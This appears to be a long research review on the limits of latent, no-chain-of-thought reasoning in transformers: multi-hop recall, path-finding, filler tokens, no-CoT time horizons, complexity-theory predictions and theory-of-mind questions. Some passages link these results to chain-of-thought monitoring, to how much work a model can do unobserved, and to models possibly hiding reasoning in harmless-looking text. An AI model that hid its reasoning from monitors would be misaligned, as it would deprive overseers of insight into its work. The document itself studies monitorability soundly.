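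The small transformer failed at depth 4 even with 8, 16 or 32 layers, but different training helped. Xu and colleagues got it to depth 6 on graphs with two branches by teaching it to write out the path and then gradually removing the written steps. They also cite Saparov and colleagues, who trained small transformers on a mixture of shallow and deep problems and reached near-perfect accuracy at 15 steps or more. Models allowed to write down the path solved graphs of depth 20 after 20 training updates.

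A model can learn the method and still be unable to take enough steps to finish. On graphs deeper than those it trained on, Qwen2.5-7B made 95% of its errors by choosing a node on the correct branch that was not next to the centre, because it did not trace the branch all the way back.

Xu and colleagues see their results as support for monitoring chains-of-thought, because models that can't plan silently have to plan in writing. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that models rarely discover a long silent procedure when they are trained only on hard problems and final answers. Ordinary training data also contains easy problems, which makes it more like the mixture that small networks were trained on when they learned to take 15 steps.

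### Combining facts from memory

Path-finding tasks put every fact in the prompt. A model can also combine facts it learned in training, but then it is hard to rule out that it also saw the combined answer there. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoids this problem by using made-up facts.

In one experiment, researchers invented 693 trios such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts from each trio, in separate documents, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 trios, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. They tested whether the models could answer this question for the other 243.

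The models mostly answered correctly when they could use a chain-of-thought. When they had to answer with only the city, they did no better than chance, although they knew the individual facts.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the model gets the first result too late to use it in the second lookup. They trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher layers. Accuracy stayed at chance, so the order of storage can't be the only obstacle. They suspect that the model learns to represent "Hay" one way when producing it as an answer, but needs a different representation to look up where Hay was born.

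The outcome changed when one of the two facts was real. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without chain-of-thought. It could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it could recall.

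*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models generalise reliably when the second hop stays within the training distribution and fail when it does not, even if they have learned both facts. This pattern fits both outcomes. The creator of Scala appeared in the model's pretraining data, probably in many contexts, while Hay's birthplace appeared only in a narrow set of fine-tuning questions.

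Newer and larger models succeed much more often at combining two real facts. Ryan Greenblatt tested them with questions that join unrelated facts, so the answers were unlikely to appear in the training data. For example, a question might ask which element's atomic number equals Mozart's age at death. The first hop gives 35 and the second gives bromine. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop ones, and every model he tested was at or near chance on four hops.

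Greenblatt got these figures by adding 300 meaningless counting tokens after each question. Without them, Gemini got 46% and 18%. Gemini has no setting that switches reasoning off, so he started its answer for it and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. Gemini may still have done some hidden reasoning, although its near-chance scores on four hops suggest that it didn't do much.

### Following facts in the prompt

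Balesni and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, putting their invented facts in the prompt with ten other trios as distractors. The model answered two-hop questions above chance.

Models do not automatically learn to take dependent steps without writing them down, even for very simple questions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers, and others replaced attention with a fixed-size memory. The two-hop test has seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asks for the birth year of one of these other people.

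Random guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. The transformers with 8 billion parameters were right about 50% of the time, which is only 0.25 on the skill scale that Xu and colleagues use. All the other models were within five points of guessing. When Allen-Zhu spread the sentences through 500 tokens of unrelated text, the 8-billion-parameter models lost most of their advantage over guessing.

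All the models got at least 99% right when the prompt stated the year directly and contained no other text, so they could read the sentences, and the second hop was the problem. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining, before the further training that turns them into assistants, and recommends including examples of reasoning over a prompt much earlier in pretraining.

Larger models with that further training can go well beyond two hops. Greenblatt gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, so it only had to match entries, and repeated the tables and the question several times. The model made no errors on two- or three-hop questions and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. When it had to recall the same kinds of facts instead, it got fewer than a third of two-hop questions right.

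### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler can't take a model beyond a fixed depth, but it can help with problems that fit within that depth. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) measured this effect in the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the word "Answer:", and the model had to reply immediately after that word. Each prompt began with five examples in the same format.

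Their tasks included these:

- Adding one fact: the age at which Mozart died plus 93.
- Adding two facts: the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.
- Two hops and a letter: the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- Equations: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?

The equations take four dependent calculations. Doubling 51 gives 102, subtracting 21 gives 81, tripling that gives 243, and subtracting 79 gives 164.

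| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Adding two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Two hops and a letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The largest gain came on the most sequential task, which seems odd if filler adds no depth. Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate results by translating each layer's activations into the words they would produce. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 works through the equations at the answer position, with early results in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With filler, the results appear in the same layer order but across many positions. The model still takes its steps one layer after another, and the extra positions seem to make those steps more reliable.

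To check that the model uses these results, Brauer and colleagues copied what it had stored at the filler positions from one set of equations into another with a different middle value. This changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but the model gave the first set's answer in only 6%.

In most cases where DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong, both numbers were present at the filler positions but their sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

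Filler helped on these tasks only when it came after the question, as we would expect, because each position can attend only to earlier text. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones, and accuracy fell again when the filler was very long. The effect also varied between models. Qwen3 480B improved only from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition.

Repeating the question has a similar effect. When Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to add two numbers it had to recall, its accuracy without worked examples rose from 65% to 85% when the question appeared five times in the prompt. Tokens in the later copies can attend to a complete earlier copy, so the model can start recalling the numbers before the end of the prompt.

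Filler did not help the Qwen3 models on the rotation puzzle, where they scored close to chance without it. The models in the table above, by contrast, got at least 18% of the questions right without filler. Filler may help only when a model can already do the computation some of the time.

### No-chain time horizons

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured the difficulty of a question by how long it takes a person to answer. A model's time horizon is the time people need for questions that the model answers correctly half the time. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and restrictions on the answer format to keep the models from reasoning in writing.

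GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. After two more years of growth, the horizon would be about six minutes at the slow end of that range and about an hour at the fast end.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the human times. Ward and colleagues had measurements for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. They also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve a question in eight attempts. GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens on this measure, and the number of tokens models reached doubled every 437 days.

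Neither the time a person takes nor the number of reasoning tokens o3-mini uses measures how many dependent steps a problem requires. Adding forty numbers may take a person three minutes, but a computer can add them in pairs and finish in six rounds. Following ten slips from locker to locker takes less than a minute but requires ten dependent steps, since each slip depends on the one before. A model may also recall an answer that a person has to work out. o3-mini's reasoning tokens include restatements and checks, so 1,500 tokens don't correspond to 1,500 steps.

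Some of the benchmarks require longer answers or several rounds of tool use, so a model runs many forward passes even if it writes no reasoning. Ward and colleagues report roughly the same trend with and without these tasks. They regard their figures as a lower bound on hidden reasoning, because better prompts could raise the figures and models might learn to encode reasoning in harmless-looking text.

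A three-minute horizon therefore measures how much work a model can do unobserved, which is useful for deciding how far to rely on monitoring, but we can't infer from it whether the model can follow four hops.

### Why the numbers don't convert into one another

| Task | Where the facts are | Model | Result without a chain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products in A5, one token per element | Elements in the prompt, multiplication learned in training | 8-layer transformer | About 110 elements, or seven rounds in pairs | He and colleagues |
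| Rotations described in words | Prompt | Qwen3-32B | At most 3% with four rotations | He and colleagues |
| Path-finding, fine-tuned | Prompt | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | Four lookups learned; seven or eight at test time | Xu and colleagues |
| Path-finding, examples in the prompt | Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Six lookups, above chance | Xu and colleagues |
| Birth years | Prompt | 8B transformers | Two hops: about 50%, against 33% for guessing | Allen-Zhu |
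| Tables for each hop, repeated | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Three hops: 100%; four hops: over 75% | Greenblatt |
| Equations with filler | Prompt | DeepSeek V3 | Four calculations: 61% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Two invented facts, learned separately | Memory | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o | Two hops: chance | Balesni and colleagues |
| One invented and one real fact | Memory | Llama 3 8B | Two hops: about 20% | Balesni and colleagues |
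| Real facts with filler | Memory | Gemini 3 Pro | Two hops: 60%; three hops: 34% | Greenblatt |
| Mixed benchmarks | Both | GPT-5.5 | Three minutes of human work; steps unknown | Ward and colleagues |

A model can combine two facts from memory only if it retrieves the first in an early enough layer and in a form that later layers can use to retrieve the second. It can know both facts perfectly and still fail for either reason, so a low score is weak evidence of how many steps its layers allow.

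When the facts are in the prompt, any layer can look up any fact, and a model can join separate pieces of the chain in parallel. The hard part is picking out the right entry among similar ones, and this gets harder as the prompt grows. That probably explains part of why Claude Opus 4.5 followed four hops through repeated tables, while the 8-billion-parameter models lost track of two hops among 500 tokens of unrelated text.

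Group products can also be computed in parallel, but a single wrong element in a product of A5 always changes the result, whereas a lookup chain depends on only a few of the facts given. The model also needs to know the product of any two of the group's 60 elements. A small network can learn this multiplication table from millions of examples, while Qwen3 had to read the relevant parts of it from the prompt.

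Belief questions can resemble either of the tasks that use the prompt. In the hearsay story, a model has to follow lookups from person to person to find where Anne thinks the ball is, much as it would trace a path back to the centre of a star. Tracking the swapped cups requires a group product. Stories in which people watch moves in plain view resemble neither task, because a model can check all the names in the question at once. GPT-5.4's six lookups therefore don't imply that its limit on belief questions is order 6.

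## Where complexity predictions fail

A single attention search can answer nested questions about moves in plain view, yet current models get most order-4 questions wrong when they answer directly. Models also do well on some problems that complexity theory classes as hard. Altabaa and colleagues measured both kinds of failed prediction by comparing seven theories' predictions with what transformers learned on 19 tasks.

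### Seven theories

Each theory sorts tasks into easy and hard. For six of them, "easy" means that a model of fixed size can do the task however long the input is. Two of the six are the circuit classes AC0 and TC0. The other theories are:

- **Star-free languages** describe transformers in which each attention head reads exactly one earlier position. They capture the order of events but not counting in cycles, such as telling odd from even.
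- **C-RASP** is a programming language that moves information between positions only by counting how many positions so far have some property. Every C-RASP program translates into a transformer.
- **MPC** (massively parallel computation) is the network of computers that Sanford and colleagues used. A task is easy if the computers can finish it in a fixed number of rounds. MPC limits how much they communicate but lets each one compute anything.
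- **BAPO** (bounded attention prefix oracles) cuts the input in two at any point. A task is easy if we can always answer from the second part, a summary of the first part with a fixed number of bits, and a fixed number of its tokens.
- **Sensitivity** is the average number of input bits that would change the answer if we flipped them one at a time. Every bit matters for telling odd from even, while the number grows only with the square root of the length for a majority vote. A task is hard if sensitivity grows in proportion to the length, because good solutions are then sharp, isolated points that training struggles to find.

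Sensitivity is the only one of the seven that concerns learning, and it applies only to yes-or-no functions of random bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every transformer lies inside TC0, so their theorem can only rule out tasks that are outside TC0. Altabaa and colleagues go further and count a task as easy if it is in TC0. If a transformer fails at one of these tasks, that doesn't contradict the theorem.

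### Nineteen tasks and three tests

The first test trains each four-layer network on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tests it on new inputs of that size. The second trains networks on sizes up to 32 and tests them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding (the way a network represents word order). In the third, five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, receive three solved examples and an input of size up to 128, with reasoning disabled.

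To pass, a model needs 90% accuracy at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores 0. For addition and brackets, 90% of answers must be entirely correct. One successful training run or language model is enough.

| Task | TC0 | C-RASP | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? Is any? | Easy | Easy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Are at least half the bits 1? | Easy | Easy | Pass | Pass | Fail |
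| Is the number of 1s odd? | Easy | Hard | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Read the symbol at a given position | Easy | Hard | Pass | – | Fail |
| Read two or three given positions: are all 1? Is any? | Easy | Hard | Fail | – | Fail |
| The same positions: is the number of 1s odd? | Easy | Hard | Fail | – | Fail |
| Two or three positions learned in training: are all 1? Is any? | Easy | Easy | Pass | Pass | – |
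| The same learned positions: is the number of 1s odd? | Easy | Easy | Pass | Pass | – |
| Add two binary numbers | Easy | Hard | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| One type of bracket, limited nesting | Easy | Easy | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| One type of bracket, any nesting | Easy | Easy | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Two types of bracket, limited nesting | Easy | Easy | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Two types of bracket, any nesting | Easy | Hard | Fail | Fail | Fail |
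| One hop | Easy | Hard | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Two hops | Easy | Hard | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Three hops | Easy | Hard | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Does the graph contain this arrow? | Easy | Hard | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Is there a route along the arrows? | Hard | Hard | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Is there a route if direction doesn't matter? | Hard | Hard | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the bracket tasks, the model has to list the symbols that may legally come next after each bracket.

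The next table shows how many outcomes each theory matched. We can compare these numbers with a simple rule that calls every task hard.

| Theory | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
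| Calling every task hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

TC0 does worse than this rule in all three tests. C-RASP beats the rule on the small networks but gets only 12 matches on language models, compared with the rule's 15. The language models passed only two of the tasks, so any theory that predicts many passes scores badly on them.

"Hard" predictions were more reliable than "easy" ones. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions for the first test were right (85%), compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones (57%). An "easy" prediction usually rests on a solution that someone built by hand, or only on the lack of a proof that no solution exists. Training may never find a solution even if one exists.

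The six wrong "hard" predictions involve just three tasks: the majority vote, reading a given position, and one hop. The theories that got the majority vote wrong assume attention picks out a fixed number of positions, while real attention can average over all of them.

A prediction that a task is hard can be correct even if its explanation is wrong. Both route tasks are probably outside TC0, but the small networks failed at them even on graphs with eight nodes, which a result about arbitrarily large graphs can't explain.

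### One hop but not two

The hop tasks are closest to nested belief. They have the same form as Sanford and colleagues' task, in which each hop leads to the symbol that followed the current symbol's previous occurrence. The sequences contain only four different symbols.

The networks learned one hop at every size, and 5 of the 27 combinations also succeeded on inputs of size 256 after training on sizes up to 32. The networks learned two hops only for sequences of eight symbols and never learned three. The summary by Altabaa and colleagues reports success on longer inputs for "k-hop induction" in general, but the networks achieved this only for k = 1.

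Lack of depth can't explain the failures, because pointer doubling needs ⌊log₂ 3⌋ + 2 = 3 layers for three hops and the networks had four. The largest networks in the second test had eight layers and also failed at two hops.

None of the theories places the boundary between one hop and two. All three hop tasks are easy according to AC0, TC0, star-free languages, MPC and BAPO, and all three are hard according to C-RASP. C-RASP is right about two and three hops, but its reason would also rule out one hop: its programs can't look something up by its content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2^m/m to find an entry by a key of m bits, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width that grows only in proportion to m.

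The four-symbol alphabet probably makes the task harder. In a sequence of length 256, each of the four symbols occurs about 64 times, and at every hop the model has to find the latest occurrence before the current position. Claude Opus 4.5 followed four hops through tables where only one entry matched at each step. A long story in which the same ball keeps moving is more like the four-symbol sequences than these tables.

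### Solutions that training misses

The clearest failure of learning is on the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd. Eight bits allow only 256 possible inputs, and in the largest runs each appeared about 2,000 times during training. Accuracy on those training examples was still 49.7% to 59.1%. Four layers can compute a table with 256 rows, so the networks failed to learn a function that was within their capacity.

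He and colleagues got a very different result on a harder version of this task. Their four-layer networks added up 128 turns of a 60-position dial with full accuracy and no chain-of-thought. Telling odd from even is the same problem with a two-position dial. One important difference is that He and colleagues gave their networks the correct running result at every position during training, while Altabaa and colleagues gave only the final answer. Other training settings also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to this.

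Running results were not enough for the task that combines four cups with a five-position dial. Networks that had them still got only a quarter of the long inputs right. Counting alone narrows the 60 possible answers to four, and the networks' accuracy is what we would expect if they learned to count and then guessed among those four.

Altabaa and colleagues also changed how they trained networks to find an arrow in a graph. They put the question before the list of arrows and labelled each arrow as a match or not. With these changes, the networks learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. Because both changes were made at once, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra labels from the effect of seeing the question first.

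Pretraining leads to different abilities. Without reasoning, the language models failed at the majority vote and at reading a given position, both of which the small networks learned. They succeeded at finding an arrow, which the small networks had failed to learn from final answers alone. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 passed most of the tasks, including those with two and three hops.

### Why order 4 fails when one search is enough

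HOPTOM is also easy in theory but hard in practice. Given correct records of who had access to what, the program by You et al. answers a question by finding the latest record that supports the full chain of names. A shallow circuit can do this for chains of up to five names. If a record has three groups of people, there are at most 3^5 = 243 ways to assign five names to groups, and the circuit can check all of them in all records at once. It then picks the latest record that passes, so the search is in AC0 however many records there are.

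AC0 and TC0 do not predict the steep fall in direct accuracy between orders 1 and 4. C-RASP probably doesn't either, because finding the most recent matching event is already difficult in C-RASP at order 1.

**Extracting the records.** A model first has to work out from prose who saw what and who knew about it. This is difficult, since faulty records caused all the program's errors in the sample that You and colleagues checked. But it does not seem to get harder with order, since accuracy was higher at order 5 than at order 2 when the models wrote the records and the program did the search. Extraction errors can therefore explain many wrong answers at every order, but probably not why direct answers get so much worse after order 3. They may explain part of the drop from order 1 to order 2, which also occurs with the program, because knowing who saw whom is harder than knowing who saw the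 ball.

**Selecting the wrong evidence.** You et al. changed the program to follow one person's beliefs at a time, working backwards, instead of searching for the full chain. With the same records, average accuracy on the narrative questions fell by 39.9 points, from about 73% to about 33%. Models that answer directly get about 40%, so a bad search method alone can produce scores as low as theirs.

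Many wrong answers match a shorter prefix, which also suggests a search problem. The search needs detailed records too, since accuracy fell by 23.5 points when You and colleagues replaced the ordered groups with a plain list of people.

Models may select the wrong evidence because they haven't learned to do a full search. Most published higher-order questions can be answered correctly by a simpler method, so if the training data is similar, models rarely need a full search during training. The hop experiments show that small networks can fail to learn a second lookup even when they have enough layers for it. A direct test would be to train a model on questions with full effective order and then try it on new plots. If it answered order-4 questions correctly in one pass, the number of layers could not have been the obstacle.

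**Limited width.** A model might have too few attention heads, or too little room at each position, to keep track of everyone at once. There is less evidence for this. Finding a jointly witnessed move takes one head, plus one per person to track who is present, and large models usually have dozens of heads per layer. Extracting all the records from prose in the same pass could need much more width. Adding filler tokens to HOPTOM questions would help test this, because filler adds only width.

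The first three causes together are the most likely explanation. Models misread some perspectives at every order, and at higher orders they also search for the wrong chain, probably because they never had to learn the right search.

### When models succeed at "hard" problems

Many results that seem to contradict a hardness result involve short inputs. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks that handled strings of up to 64 bracket pairs with no limit on nesting depth, which AC0 circuits can't do for inputs of every length. Their networks also learned the majority vote on 256 bits using low-precision arithmetic, although constant-precision transformers are limited to AC0, which can't compute majority for all lengths. Neither result contradicts a theorem, because both involve inputs of limited length. A belief question about a story with ten swaps is similarly short, because a model can combine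 the swaps in four rounds.

Typical inputs can also be much easier than the worst ones. Suppose we ask whether Blair considers it possible that Ayla's 20 coins meet a list of conditions. Each condition has the form "coin 3 shows heads, or coin 8 shows tails, or coin 15 shows heads", with the coins and faces chosen at random. Each condition rules out one eighth of all combinations.

With 10 conditions, about 2^20 × (7/8)^10 ≈ 276,000 combinations satisfy all of them on average, so "yes" is almost always right. With 200 conditions, the average number falls to about 0.000003, so "no" is almost always right. The problem is NP-complete, but a model could do very well on either set using only the number of conditions.

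Ordinary benchmarks mix easy and hard cases in unknown proportions. He and colleagues let four open-weight reasoning models finish their chains on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, then replaced the chains with filler. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, with the largest model solving the most. He and colleagues interpret these as the problems that need no serial computation, but the models could also have remembered some of the answers from training.

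Symmetry can also shrink a problem. A model can solve the muddy children puzzle by counting muddy faces, so a high score on it is little evidence that the model can reason over exponentially many possible worlds.

Shortcuts in the questions have the same effect, and they help people too. A 2023 study by Wilson and colleagues, cited by You and colleagues, found that people could solve some deeply nested questions by following only part of the chain. Their performance dropped sharply when the questions blocked this strategy.

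### Does PSPACE-completeness rule out theory of mind?

Even though epistemic logic is PSPACE-complete and one forward pass can compute only what is in TC0, it doesn't follow that transformers can't do theory of mind.

Uniform TC0 has been proved strictly smaller than PSPACE, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can answer in one pass every question that dynamic epistemic logic can express. That part of the argument is sound, but the conclusion about theory of mind doesn't follow, for several reasons.

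Epistemic logic covers several problems, and the task of a story's reader resembles model checking in dynamic epistemic logic rather than satisfiability. This model checking is PSPACE-complete only if the stories can be arbitrarily complicated.

The hardness proof in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) uses stories very different from those in a false-belief test. It turns a logical statement with 20 variables into a story with 21 people, 20 updates and a question of order 22. A problem can be hard in general but easy for the small subset of cases people encounter, such as stories with few updates and few possible events in each update.

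The general problem is already NP-hard for questions of order 1, the order used in the Sally-Anne test. People and language models pass that test, so the hardness of the general problem doesn't show that they can't answer such questions.

Even for the general problem, the theorem implies only that a model must get some sufficiently long inputs wrong. Theory of mind doesn't require perfect accuracy on inputs of unlimited length, or the ideal reasoning that the logic assumes.

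Finally, a transformer can overcome the limits of a single forward pass by using chain-of-thought. With a chain-of-thought of polynomial length, it can solve every problem in P. It still can't solve PSPACE-complete problems unless P = PSPACE, but the same is true of any program that runs in polynomial time.

Cognitive scientists have faced the same puzzle about people. People seem to use theory of mind every day, yet many researchers believe that computing it is intractable. Van de Pol and colleagues, who describe this paradox, assume that people can only have abilities that are computable in a realistic amount of time. If a formal model of an ability is intractable, the model must be too general, and the task is to find out which restrictions make it tractable. By the same reasoning, if a transformer reliably answers a set of belief questions in one pass, those questions must have some structure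 that makes them easier than the general problem.

### What complexity results still rule out

Complexity results are most useful when they predict a specific accuracy in advance. For the task of composing a long series of even rearrangements of five cups, He and colleagues predicted that a model without the content of its chain of thought would do no better than guessing, or 1.67% accuracy. When they replaced the chains of their small networks with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.48% and 1.88%.

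Reinforcement learning made no difference. He and colleagues trained networks with three such methods, and the networks scored 71% to 80% with chain-of-thought and 1.4% to 1.9% without it.

A drop to chance accuracy after an intervention is weak evidence on its own, because an unfamiliar input could also make a network fail. The networks that never used a chain of thought are a fairer test, and they also failed once the list was too long for their number of layers.

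The limit applies to belief questions when the number of swaps among five or more containers keeps growing and everyone named in the question sees the swaps. Like the prediction for the cups, this assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Training can't remove this limit. A model trained to imitate the answers of a model that uses chain-of-thought still has only one forward pass. He et al. point out that the same limit applies to diffusion language models, which revise a whole text in several steps, if the number of steps is fixed in advance.

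Similar limits apply when the number of people in a chain of hearsay grows, or when both the Kripke model and a chain of "considers it possible" statements grow. If the number of private events is unbounded, even a chain-of-thought of polynomial length isn't enough unless P = PSPACE. These limits don't cover adding more names to a question about moves in plain view.

These results can also help us decide how to fix a failure. If a model loses track of the coin after a hundred swaps, it probably needs more layers or chain-of-thought. If it fails at order 4 in a short story where one search would be enough, extra layers may not help, and training on questions without shortcuts is a better first thing to try.
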